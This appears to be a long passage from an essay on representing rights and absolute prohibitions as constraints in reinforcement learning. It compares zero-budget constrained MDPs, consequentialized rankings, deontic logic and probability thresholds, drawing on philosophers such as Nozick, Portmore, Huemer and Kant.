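$$\sum_{s,a}x_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x_\pi(s,a)=0\;\text{ for every forbidden pair }(s,a).$$

This encoding represents the ban exactly, because it permits only and all the policies that have no chance of ever performing the act. It also avoids the objections to summing. Averaging cannot hide a rare violation, and discounting cannot reduce one to nothing. Violations against different people or of different rights cannot offset each other, and any positive weights give the same result. One cost can therefore encode any number of bans.

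The encoding works only if it counts just the office's own violations. If the designer sets a zero budget for all violations, including the thief's, both of the office's options exceed it. She must also avoid negative costs, since a credit for each well-kept record could offset a violation.

Deleting the forbidden action from the agent's options has some practical advantages over a zero budget. It works from the start of training, whereas an agent with a budget may violate rights while it learns not to. It also covers states the policy would never reach, where a zero budget imposes no constraint. With a zero budget, nothing lowers the multiplier during training, because the cost can never drop below the limit.

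Even a constraint with exceptions can take the form of a ban. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes Frances Kamm's proposal that people who think one may kill to save at least fifty lives can accept an absolute prohibition on killing to save fewer than fifty. A CMDP can express this prohibition by giving killing a cost of 1 in every state where fewer than fifty lives depend on it and setting the budget to zero. A penalty equal to fifty lives would not rule out all such killings, because saving forty lives and a large enough sum of money could together outweigh it.

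### When no policy can obey

*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) describes a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high winds. Each move succeeds with probability 0.7, and otherwise the wind pushes the drone in another direction. The designers want the drone to avoid a playground, but no policy does so with probability above 0.998. A zero budget on entering the playground would therefore rule out every policy.

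Entering the playground is a result that depends on the wind as well as the drone. Steering towards it is an act, so the drone can obey a ban on doing so as long as it has another move. But it might still drift over the playground more often than necessary, for example if it flies along the fence. To protect the children, a designer needs to limit the risk of drifting over the playground as well as ban steering towards it.

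If no policy can meet a zero budget, the CMDP has no solution, but a learning algorithm may still produce a policy. The multiplier then keeps rising, which pushes the agent towards the lowest achievable cost. In the version with the software fault, the agent would share Ann's record, because one violation has a lower cost than two. The designer meant the constraint as a prohibition, but it now works as a goal of minimising violations, which is what Nozick rejects.

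One remedy is to make sure that the agent always has an action that violates no one's rights, such as stopping or handing the case to a caseworker. An agent that may always do nothing can obey any number of bans at once, but duties to act can conflict. If every claimant has a right to a hearing this week and there are too few caseworkers, the office will violate someone's right whatever it does.

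### Duties as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers have their own version of the claim that costs are enough. Act-consequentialism holds that an act is right if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. To *consequentialize* a theory based on duties is to find a ranking of outcomes that gives the same verdicts under this rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a general recipe that ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The outcome includes the act itself, so an outcome can rank lower because a promise was broken, even if breaking it had no further effects.

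As with Skalse and Abate's reward for each prescribed action, somebody must already know the verdicts.

Some philosophers think a suitable ranking would explain our duties better than the original theory. Others, such as Jamie Dreier, think the two differ only in notation. Seth Lazar wants such a ranking for a practical purpose, to apply decision theory to duties when information is imperfect. A designer who writes duties into a CMDP has a similar purpose.

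#### A ranking for each agent

A single ranking for everyone cannot express a constraint against killing. Howard explains why in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, using a case in which Hans, Franz and Jens can each kill one innocent person to prevent the other two from killing. The constraint forbids each of them to kill.

Write C(H) for the cost of the outcome in which only Hans kills, C(HF) for the one in which Hans and Franz both kill, and so on. To forbid Hans from killing, the outcome in which the other two kill must have a lower cost than the one in which he does. The same applies to Jens. An additional killing must also always raise the cost. Together, these conditions give

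$$C(JF)<C(H)<C(HF)<C(J)<C(JF),$$

which is impossible, since no number is less than itself.

The usual solution is to give each agent its own ranking. In Hans's ranking, one killing by Hans is worse than two by the others, and the same holds for Jens and his own killings. CMDPs can easily represent such rankings because a per-step cost depends on the agent's own action. Three copies of the same program, each incurring costs only for its own actions, would all refuse to kill.

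Howard proposes keeping a shared ranking but describing outcomes from the agent's point of view, so that "I kill" can rank below "Hans kills" even if I am Hans. The three copies also fit this description, since they share one cost function and differ only in whose action it applies to.

A constraint may also forbid an act that would prevent the agent's own later violations, as in the version with the software fault. The ranking must then depend on time as well. Schroeder notes that a rule against lying now to prevent many future lies requires a present lie to count as far worse than one's own later lies, and infinitely worse if the rule is absolute. The next day, that day's lies must carry the extra weight, so the agent's costs change every day, and it may abandon a plan it approved the day before. A ban on lying in every state requires no such changes, which a fixed table of costs could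 not represent.

#### Portmore's defence

Portmore thinks rankings can handle constraints better than Nozick's prohibitions do. On his view, we should act in whatever way best achieves the ends we ought to have, and one of those ends is to avoid treating people merely as means. He gives this end priority over reducing murders in general, but he allows an agent to murder one person to prevent more than m murders by others, or more than n of its own, where m is larger than n.

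One way to write this as a sum is to give a present murder a cost of 100, a later murder by the same agent a cost of 5, and a murder by anyone else a cost of 1. Preventing more than a hundred murders by others, or more than twenty later murders of one's own, then outweighs committing one now. This sum does not preserve Nozick's idea that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, because preventing enough murders always justifies the sacrifice. Portmore accepts this. He thinks that if people's worth could never be traded against anything, killing in self-defence would be wrong.

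He also gives a case that counts against strict prohibitions. Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house, but he can keep only his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. Most people think he should break his promise to Mark. If breaking that promise would instead help David keep two promises, most people think Joe should keep his own. Assigning a cost of 1 to each promise Joe breaks gives both answers. A ban on breaking promises gives the second answer but rules out both of Joe's options in the first case.

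Kamm describes a man who has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots a sixth and puts the body over it. Critics object that someone who wants to minimise his own killings should shoot. Portmore answers that the man already treated the five merely as means when he planted the bomb. The man can't change that now, and shooting the sixth would mean treating another person the same way.

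A designer makes this distinction by choosing when to apply the cost. If she applies it when people die, shooting costs 1 and refusing costs 5. If she applies it when the agent uses people, planting the bomb costs the same whether or not the agent later shoots, and shooting adds 1, so the agent has no reason to shoot a new victim to make up for planting the bomb.

#### Situations in which every act is wrong

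Campbell Brown argues that some theories cannot be turned into rankings, because they allow dilemmas in which every available act is forbidden. If there are finitely many options and the ranking has no cycles, at least one option has nothing above it, so consequentialism permits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible, while Martin Peterson suggests using a ranking with a cycle. If A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, each option has another above it, so all three are wrong. Brown denies that a ranking of outcomes can contain a cycle.

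A single reward also cannot represent a dilemma in a finite problem, because some policy always scores at least as well as every other. Budgets can represent one, because they can exclude every policy. When the software fault leaves the office with no innocent option, an empty permitted set accurately reflects a theory on which every option is wrong. But it doesn't help the office choose among those options, when it matters a great deal which are worse.

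#### Emet's objection

In *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value*, Emet (2010) argues that ranking outcomes separately for each agent makes the constraint self-centred. He assumes that a worse outcome deserves more disfavour. So if John killing one person is worse, relative to John, than George killing two, John ought to view his own killing with more disfavour than George's two. Emet thinks John would then be overestimating his own importance. He points out that nobody thinks a person's own good deeds deserve such special favour, and that someone who insists on helping a stranger when another person could help slightly better only wants the glory.

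Emet thinks the constraint comes from the victim, who has a claim on how others treat her but not on which outcomes they prefer. In another of his examples, breaking one of Jane's legs would keep her from a trip on which she would break both. She would be better off, but nobody may do it against her will. An agent minimising a cost that counts Jane's broken legs would break one to save her from breaking two, whereas a ban on injuring people without their consent would forbid this.

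Portmore replies that a constraint can be based on the victim's worth and still apply through the agent's ends. People's worth requires an agent to respect them, respecting them requires adopting the end of not using them, and the ranking follows from that end. In his example, you have poisoned Valentino, Yasmin has poisoned Vladimir and Vasily, and you have enough antidote to save either Valentino or the other two. Someone whose aim is to avoid becoming a murderer would save Valentino. On Portmore's view, you may save the other two, because you have already used Valentino and saving him would not undo that.

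This is a good answer to the charge that his ranking must favour clean hands. But it doesn't show that an explanation has to go through preferences, since Emet's goes directly from the victim's claim to the act.

### Whether the reason matters to a machine

Schroeder accepts for the sake of argument that every plausible theory has an equivalent ranking. He objects that the ranking may give the right verdicts for the wrong reason. People can use it to work out what they ought to do, but it does not explain why in any straightforward way.

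The reason for a rule matters when the agent meets a case that the designer's model left out. It makes no practical difference for an agent with a fixed policy in a fully described environment, because two encodings that permit the same policies allow the same conduct. A designer's costs cover only the states in her model, whereas philosophers ask for a ranking that agrees with the original theory in every possible world.

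Suppose every record in the office's training data belonged to someone who had refused consent, and Ann now agrees to release hers. Her consent lifts the ban if its purpose is to let claimants control their records, but not if its purpose is to keep the office from ever releasing a record. Both explanations fit all the training cases. They also differ if the office works out Ann's diagnosis from her purchases and passes that on, since it has released no record.

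A designer can build part of the reason for a ban into the cost. She can assign the cost to passing on private information about someone who has not agreed, rather than to releasing a file. The ban then covers the diagnosis without a new rule. How well this works depends on whether the agent can recognise private information and consent, and it will sometimes be unsure.

Merging rights and benefits into a single ranking also hides the difference between violating a constraint and doing too little good. Schroeder calls an act "better-but-wrong" if it violates a constraint but has a better outcome than some permissible alternative, as when a doctor secretly vaccinates children against their parents' wishes. In a single ranking, the doctor's act may come just below the least good permissible act, next to giving slightly too little to charity. Yet it seems the people affected should respond differently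 to the two acts. A CMDP distinguishes them because the vaccination has a high reward and exceeds a budget, but the Lagrangian score loses this distinction by combining reward and cost into one number.

Schroeder also warns that a framework makes some moral views easier to include than others. Health economists often measure the burden of disease by adding up years of life lost to death or disability. In 1996, Christopher Murray reviewed evidence that most people also care how health is distributed. But he left distribution out of the calculation because the evidence conflicted on the details. The plain sum was the default, and changing it required a consensus. Someone who starts from a table of harms may leave out rights in the same way, without deciding that they do not matter.

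### Duties written in logic

Some researchers state duties in *deontic logic*, a formal language for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, instead of translating them into costs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas apply this to the drone. Its reward is 10 points at the hospital and −1 everywhere else. Separately, it has an obligation to avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75. They argue that stating the obligation explicitly makes the trade-off easier to see than adjusting the reward would.

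They present one algorithm that checks whether an agent's best policy meets an obligation, and another that changes the policy if it does not. The second calculates how small changes in the drone's choices would affect its reward and its chance of avoiding the playground. When that chance is below 0.75, the algorithm changes the policy to increase it. Otherwise, it changes the policy to increase the reward. The unconstrained policy had an expected reward of 142 but almost always crossed the playground. Under the corrected policy, the chance of avoiding the playground settled around the required 0.75, with a reward of almost 120. A method that averaged the direction that increases the reward and the direction that increases the chance of avoidance kept the drone away from the playground almost every time, but its reward fell below 110.

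For this obligation, the logic is clearer than a CMDP but no more expressive. In a CMDP, a designer could give the drone's first entry into the playground an undiscounted cost of 1 and set the budget at 0.25. Like any positive budget, this one permits some violations, and the drone may enter the playground on up to one flight in four. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should reflect the risk that stakeholders are willing to accept. The threshold therefore limits the risk to the children but does not protect them with a side constraint.

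In another experiment, researchers generated 24 random grids and required an agent to avoid squares containing coins with a probability above 0.75. A *shield*, a program that blocks forbidden actions, kept the agent safe as it explored. When the agent trained only for reward behind the shield, its probability of compliance without the shield fell below 0.2 on average. It had never learned to avoid the squares because the shield had always stopped it. A designer who blocks forbidden actions during training therefore has to keep blocking them when the agent is in use.

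The logic is more helpful for duties that arise after something has gone wrong. In one test, the drone ought to head for a checkpoint, but if it slips north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start with a probability of at least 0.6 so that it can try again. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north and confirmed that it had this second obligation. A zero budget has no equivalent, because after a violation the total exceeds the limit whatever the agent does next.

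Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, begin with a policy that meets the obligation. They find it by computing the policy most likely to succeed, so the method cannot start if that policy falls short of the obligation. The algorithm then goes through the states one by one and changes an action only if the change raises the reward and the policy still meets the obligation. They prove that it ends with a policy that no single permissible change can improve.

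This policy may still be far from the best. The algorithm found the best policy in four steps on a four-state problem, but it got stuck at a worse policy on a six-state problem in which a robot had to reach a goal without crossing a hazard. Occasional random changes helped it escape, but even with the best setting it found the best policy in only 42 of 100 runs. Both problems are tiny, so the results are weak evidence of how the algorithm would perform for agents with realistic caseloads.

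The logic in both papers is still consequentialist, because it defines an agent's obligations as whatever its best strategies guarantee, and "best" means highest expected utility. Makarova and Abbas therefore distinguish the reward for the agent's task from a second, unstated reward that the obligation implies. They suspect that for some obligations there is no per-step reward of this second kind. The designer would then have to assign a utility to each complete history, and she would need the obligation stated in logic to decide which histories deserve a high one.

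## Rights when the agent is unsure

So far the office has known whether sharing a record would violate someone's right, but agents are often unsure. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A bystander can save them only by shooting him. Suppose that people may kill a murderer to stop him, but may never kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. The bystander does not know whether the skier is attempting murder or is unaware that anyone is below him.

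If the ban covers every act with any chance of killing an innocent person, it forbids the bystander to shoot, but it also forbids driving a friend to the airport. Huemer adds that almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten, so an absolute ban on breaking promises would forbid nearly everything. If the ban covers only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person, it almost never applies. The obvious compromise is to forbid an act when the probability of a violation is above some threshold, say 5 percent.

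A designer who sets a zero budget has the same problem, because no policy can meet it if every action carries some risk. Zero budgets work in practice because the designer has already decided which remote risks to ignore and given them a probability of exactly zero in her model.

### Small risks that add up

Jackson and Smith's objection to thresholds uses two skiers, each about to kill a different group of ten. Suppose each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, and a bystander may kill someone only if the chance of innocence is below 5 percent. He may then shoot either skier. But if he shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8 percent, which is above the threshold. The threshold would therefore forbid him to kill both with a single bullet, even though it permits him to shoot each one separately.

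The benefits office would soon run into this. Suppose it shares a claimant's medical record with a hospital whenever it holds a signed consent form, and each form independently has a 1 percent chance of being invalid. Every act of sharing is well below the threshold. After a hundred of them, the expected number of violations is 1, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

The office could apply the threshold to the whole sequence instead, so that each risk uses up part of a shared allowance. Huemer argues that this would make criminal justice impossible in a large society. He imagines courts that punish people only if their chance of innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, which is one in 20,000 if the threshold is 5 percent. A million convictions at that level of risk would still include about fifty innocent people. If each jury counts only its own convictions,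 the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. Jurors who have already convicted someone with a 4 percent chance of innocence might need to be 99 percent sure of the next defendant's guilt, while others need to be only 95 percent sure.

### A threshold for each person

In a 2008 reply to Jackson and Smith, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch apply the threshold separately to the risk that each person faces, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains. The bystander may then shoot both skiers, with one bullet or two, because neither has more than a 4 percent chance of being wronged. In a CMDP, this means giving each person a separate cost and budget.

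Risks to the same person still add up, for example if the office shares Ann's record many times on doubtful forms. Huemer's main objection is a different case, in which a soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10 percent chance that all of them are innocent and a 90 percent chance that all are combatants. Or he can let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people.

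| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Chance of killing any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Average deaths in the worst tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.101 | 1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 10% | 50 | 500 |
| Destroy a city | 10% | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the risk to each person is limited to 10 percent, the soldier may destroy a city but may not shoot the brother. A 10 percent limit on the chance of killing anyone innocent rules out destroying a city, but the bomb still ranks above the bullet. Huemer thinks shooting the brother is the least objectionable tactic and destroying a city the worst. Ranking the tactics by expected deaths gives that order, and so does ranking them by average deaths in the worst tenth of cases. Both measures avoid an absurd answer here because they add up harms to different people,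 although doing so caused serious problems in the headache example.

### Where a threshold could come from

Critics also object that any threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can say why it should be 5 percent and not 6. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney argues that choosing a *stochastically dominated* option is never reasonable, and derives a threshold from this principle. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level.

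In his example, a man has a ticket to a game but may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If the chance that he promised is 50 percent, both options have a 50 percent chance of being worth at least 20. But painting is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50 percent chance of that, so he must paint. If the chance that he promised is 49 percent, the game has a 51 percent chance of being worth at least 20, against 49 percent for painting. Painting no longer dominates, and he may go to the game.

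A threshold of 50 percent is very lenient, though not arbitrary. It would let a judge punish someone who has a 49 percent chance of being innocent. Tarsney agrees that this seems wrong, and points out that dominance is only a minimum requirement and other principles may add to it. He also reports that the threshold can fall close to zero when the agent is very uncertain about what else is at stake.

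For risks that add up, Tarsney proposes judging each choice by itself. Constraints forbid an agent to violate a right even to prevent its own later violations, so he thinks they never allow trade-offs between choices. Killing two skiers with one bullet still involves two choices if the bystander could have shot either alone. But if he can only hit both or neither, he has a single choice, whose risk may exceed the threshold. The bystander may therefore kill both with one bullet only if he could also have shot them separately, which Tarsney concedes is extremely counterintuitive. The rule looks even worse for an agent that acts thousands of times. Without a stricter principle, the agent could take a hundred actions with a 49 percent risk each and violate about 49 rights without making a forbidden choice.

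In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that the inconsistency affects every fixed limit on an act's own risk, whether the limit is on the probability of a violation, the expected number of violations or some other statistic. As long as some risks are permissible, enough of them can add up to the equivalent of a forbidden one. A fixed limit also rules out all options equally when they all exceed it, even if one is much less wrong than the others.

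He therefore compares the available options with one another. On one version of his view, the agent minimises expected wrongdoing and considers benefits only to break ties. This gives consistent answers, but the bystander must let ten people die if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. His earlier paper, *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018), combined such a ranking with a rule for ignoring small probabilities.

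The other version puts an upper limit on the total value of doing good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 and killing an innocent person is worth −1,000. Saving any number of lives then can't justify killing an innocent person for certain, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of up to 10 percent of doing so. The drawback resembles that of capping the cost of mild impairments. An agent that has already saved enough people to be near the limit has almost no reason to take even a tiny risk of killing someone in order to save ten more.

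Huemer would give up absolute bans. If a violation that is sure to happen counts for W, he counts a violation with probability p as pW. An act with benefit b is then worth doing if b > pW. A hundred such acts are worth doing if 100b > 100pW, which is the same condition, so grouping the acts differently never changes the answer. In reinforcement learning, this is a fixed penalty for each violation, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the right.

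### Rounding small risks away

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) wants to keep absolute bans in a form that designers could train into a machine. His agent calculates the expected violations of duty for each option and rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number n. It chooses the option with the lowest rounded figure and breaks ties by expected value.

Suppose n is 0.1, so the agent rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.1. A 1 percent risk of killing one person means 0.01 expected deaths, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take that risk for a good enough reason. The same risk of killing a thousand people means ten expected deaths, which rounding leaves unchanged. A rule that ignored every 1 percent probability would treat the two cases alike. Rounding also helps when every option is dangerous. If one option has 0.32 expected deaths and another has 0.31, both round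 to 0.3, and the agent may choose the first if it would also cure billions of headaches.

Barrington mentions a loophole in a footnote. Someone who may not kill could split the killing into a hundred acts, each with a 1 percent chance of causing the death. Each risk rounds to zero, although together they amount to one expected death. He suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, so the agent must remember how much risk it has taken. A designer could also add the risks before rounding, so that they total one expected death, as they do in an expected total cost.

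Another of Barrington's examples shows how his rule differs from maximising expected value. Ronnie is aiming a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its hundred chambers is loaded. If chamber 1 is loaded, firing will kill Amber, but not firing will let many other people die. If any other chamber is loaded, firing will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew that chamber 1 was loaded, he would be forbidden to fire. If he knew that it was not, he would have no reason to fire. But since he does not know, the 1 percent risk rounds to zero, and he ought to fire for the sake of the people he might save.

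Barrington accepts this result because Ronnie's uncertainty removes the ban but not the possible benefit. But the result also gives Ronnie a reason not to look inside the gun. If he looked, he would not fire, no matter what he saw, and would lose the chance to save anyone. An office that followed this rule could have a similar reason not to check its consent forms.

### What a budget of one hundredth permits

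Suppose the expected number of violations in Ronnie's case must not exceed 0.01. Firing without looking meets this limit. So does looking first and firing only if chamber 1 is loaded, which happens with probability 0.01. Looking first earns more reward because it saves the same people and never frightens Amber needlessly. An agent under this limit has no reason to avoid the information, but it fires after learning that the shot will kill her. The limit therefore allows the agent to commit a violation deliberately and with certainty, provided that this happens in only one run out of a hundred.

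Safe reinforcement learning also uses other kinds of limit. In *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan (2025) distinguishes limits on the expected total cost, limits on the probability of exceeding a budget, and limits that must hold with probability 1. Each also has an *anytime* version, which must hold at every point of the run. The anytime requirement makes no difference for rights, because the count of violations never goes down. Other researchers limit the *tail average* (the average total cost in the worst runs) or the cost of each step.

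The table applies these limits to three ways of acting. In the last column, the agent takes a hundred independent risks of 1 percent each, as the office does with its consent forms.

| Limit | Fire without looking | Look, and fire only if it will kill Amber | Take a hundred 1% risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations at most 0.01 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| Chance of any violation at most 0.01 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
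| Average of the worst tenth of runs at most 0.1 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| No violation on any run | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Risk of each act at most 0.01 | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

Someone who accepts small risks but objects to knowingly killing Amber would let the agent fire without looking but not do either of the other two things. None of these limits allows the first and forbids the other two. A limit on violations over whole runs doesn't depend on what the agent knew when it acted, and a limit on single acts doesn't depend on how many acts there are.

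A designer can combine the two by keeping a record of risk. At each step, let ρ be the probability that the chosen act violates a right, given everything the agent knows. She adds these probabilities up in the state and requires the total to stay within 0.01 on every run:

$$\sum_t \rho(s_t,a_t)\le 0.01\quad\text{on every run}.$$

Firing without looking adds 0.01 to the total, which is allowed, but firing after seeing that chamber 1 is loaded adds 1, which is not. A series of a hundred 1 percent risks also adds up to 1, so it is not allowed either. Some existing methods have the mechanisms needed to track a budget like this. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) stores the remaining budget in the state and uses it to determine which actions are safe. According to *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), Sauté RL also adds the remaining budget to the state,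 and changes the reward so that the agent aims never to exceed the budget.

The record counts risks even when they cause no harm. Barrington similarly suggests that training should punish an agent for prescribing a painkiller with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient, even when the patient survives. If the limit is on the expected total, it makes no difference whether the designer adds 0.5 for each prescription or 1 for each death. If the limit applies to every run, the choice matters, because counting only deaths lets an agent keep prescribing the drug as long as its patients happen to survive. Counting the risk also fits the view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that recklessly endangering people can violate their rights even if nobody gets hurt.

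This repair has the same weakness as Barrington's rule, because an agent that may fire only while ignorant has a reason to stay ignorant. The designer would need to add a separate duty to check whenever checking is easy, such as a ban on sharing a record before someone has examined the consent form.

### What adding up risks gets right

Summed costs do something here that a threshold for each act cannot. Let D be the number of violations in a run. If there is at least one violation, D is at least 1, and otherwise it is 0. Taking averages over all runs gives

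$$\Pr(D\ge 1)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[D]\;=\;\sum_t \Pr(\text{violation at step }t).$$

By the *union bound*, an undiscounted budget of 0.05 on expected violations guarantees that the chance of any violation is at most 5 percent, however many acts the agent performs and however their risks are related. If the office shares a hundred records with a risk of 0.05 percent each, the risks add up to 5 percent, and the chance of at least one violation is 4.9 percent if violations are independent. A limit of 1 percent per act gives no such guarantee, because after a thousand independent acts at that limit, a violation is more than 99.9 percent likely.

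Discounting removes the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a risk of one in 10,000 at every step has a discounted total of at most 0.01, however long the process runs. But an agent that keeps taking such independent risks forever will eventually violate a right.

The bound can also be much higher than the true probability. Suppose a hundred consent forms use the same wording, which has a 1 percent chance of being legally invalid. The office then has a 1 percent chance of violating a hundred people's rights and otherwise violates nobody's. The risks still add up to 1, as they would for a hundred forms with independent 1 percent risks, where the chance of at least one violation is 63 percent. A designer who cares how many people the office wrongs may want to treat the two cases alike, but the sum would be too strict for one who cares whether it wrongs anyone at all.

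Huemer's point about juries also applies to a shared allowance. If the office uses up its yearly allowance by November, it cannot share the record of a claimant who needs hospital treatment in December, even if her form is as reliable as everyone else's. Giving each claimant a separate allowance avoids this but no longer limits the total. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits her. By that test, the December claimant could object to an allowance that always runs out before winter, but not to a small risk that every claimant shares and gains from.

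### Agents that use up their allowance

A limit on the probability of violations can give an agent a reason to commit them. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two actions. The first has a cost of 0 and is certain to be unsafe, and the second has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety is 25 percent, the agent minimizes its expected cost by tossing a fair coin between them. Half the time, it therefore chooses the first action, even though that action is certain to be unsafe, because it has the lower cost.

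Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the costs of safe runs, since an airline does not care how much fuel a crashed plane saved. The agent then gains nothing by giving up. In the small example, always trying is now among the best policies, and it is safe half the time. In a simulation, a delivery robot had to reach its target safely with probability 0.6. The standard policy sometimes abandoned the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. The new policy reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7, but Schmid and colleagues note that unsafe runs may have higher costs.

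The repair only partly suits rights. It would stop the office from violating a claimant's right to save staff time. But if one record leaks in March, everything the office does for the rest of the year stops counting, even though its other claimants still need their money. A designer could instead disregard only what the office gains from the violation itself, if she can identify it.

### Computing and learning the limits

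When the environment is known, a linear program finds the best policy under limits on expected totals. McMahan reports that the problem is NP-hard under the other limits, even when the agent may choose at random, and gives the first polynomial-time approximation for limits on probability. His algorithm finds a policy with at least as much reward as the best permitted one, but the policy may exceed the limits by a small amount ε that the designer chooses.

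To do this, it turns a limit on the whole run into a choice at each step. Suppose the office may still cause 0.05 expected violations, and its next act has a risk of 0.01. A difficult claim follows with probability 0.2 and an easy one with probability 0.8. The office can allow itself 0.12 if the claim is difficult and 0.02 if it is easy, because

$$0.01+0.2\times0.12+0.8\times0.02=0.05.$$

The algorithm chooses these allowances together with the action, and rounds the running sums to keep the number of combinations manageable.

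The margin ε matters little for an absolute ban. If every violation costs 1 and no run may contain any, allowing a total cost of up to 0.01 still permits no violations. But ε does loosen a limit on probability. If ε is 0.01, a permitted chance of 1 percent can become 2 percent.

The computation is also easier for rights than for harms of many sizes, where much of the difficulty comes from the huge number of totals that different costs can produce. To limit the chance of any violation, the agent needs only one yes-or-no entry in its state, recording whether a violation has already happened. A designer who tracks the total of past risks instead has to round it, because it can take many more values.

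An office usually has to estimate its risks from data. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give a method that keeps every error on the safe side. It rounds the remaining budget down and each cost up. It then works backwards from the end of the run to calculate the probability of exceeding the budget from each state, assuming the worst environment that is plausible given the data. With high probability, any policy that passes this test meets the true limit. If no policy passes, the algorithm reports the question as unresolved.

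Lu and Yi also prove that no method can succeed with less data in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Part of the data requirement grows with 1/ρ², where ρ is now the safety margin, the gap between the permitted probability of exceeding the budget and the probability under the policy used for comparison. Halving the margin quadruples this part. A margin of one percentage point requires about 10,000 samples for every pair of state and action, before other factors. These results concern only the amount of data. Lu and Yi assume that the designer already has a program that can solve the planning problem.

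## Dignity, domination and harms that the outcome does not show

An office can keep every record private, pay every valid claim on time and still treat its claimants badly. It might insult them when it pays, or keep the power to cut them off whenever it likes. It might also cause losses that look the same in the statistics as losses it failed to prevent. Counting lost weeks or leaked records does not capture any of this, so a designer has to work out what else a cost could depend on.

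### Price and dignity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant divides everything people value into things with a price and things with dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it. Skill and hard work have a market price, and wit has what he calls an affective price, because people enjoy it. Whatever "admits of no equivalent" has dignity, and he thinks only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, have it. He adds that we violate dignity when we bring it into a calculation with price.

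A summed cost conflicts with this even when no money is involved. Suppose the office questions some claimants about their illnesses at a counter where others can hear, and has a budget of ten such interviews a month. Under this budget, Ben's humiliation is equivalent to Ann's, since sparing one of them lets the office humiliate the other. A budget of zero prevents this exchange because it allows no such interviews.

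However, even a zero budget has a shadow price. Suppose an interview in a private room takes 20 extra minutes of staff time, or 60 if the claimant uses a wheelchair, because the only accessible room is in another building. Allowing one interview at the counter would then save up to 60 minutes. This seems to value dignity in staff time, and the office would save the most time by humiliating a wheelchair user with an interview at the counter.

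The best reply is that a shadow price measures what the office gives up by keeping to the limit, and does not justify exceeding it. If a law against bribery costs a builder a contract worth £1 million, that does not mean he may pay a bribe to win one worth more. The shadow price can also change while the claimants and their dignity stay the same. For example, it falls from 60 minutes to 20 if the office opens an accessible room downstairs.

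The mathematics supports this reply when the budget is zero. A zero budget leads to the same conduct as a penalty of 61 minutes per counter interview, a penalty of 61 million, or a conviction that no number is high enough. The encoding is consistent with the last of these views, which Kant held.

A positive budget is harder to defend. A designer who allows ten counter interviews, when 20 more minutes of staff time would reduce them to nine, has decided that preventing one person's humiliation is not worth 20 minutes. A manager who sees the shadow price of 60 minutes could also treat it as a real price and relax the ban because it takes too much time. The manager could instead respond to the same figure by building the accessible room.

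Some philosophers doubt that dignity is a value, even an infinite one. In *The dignity of humanity*, Bader argues that it is a status. Someone has this status if they are among those for whom a person's maxim, the principle she acts on, must be able to hold as a universal law. Such a status does not come in amounts that can be added up, so a ban suits it better than a very large cost.

But a ban covers acts, whereas Kant tests the principle behind an act. He thinks a lying promise is wrong because the liar uses the victim for a purpose the victim could not share. He also thinks people should adopt one another's ends as their own, as far as they can. An office could obey every ban and still fail to meet that requirement by never helping anyone more than it had to.

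### What a refusal expresses

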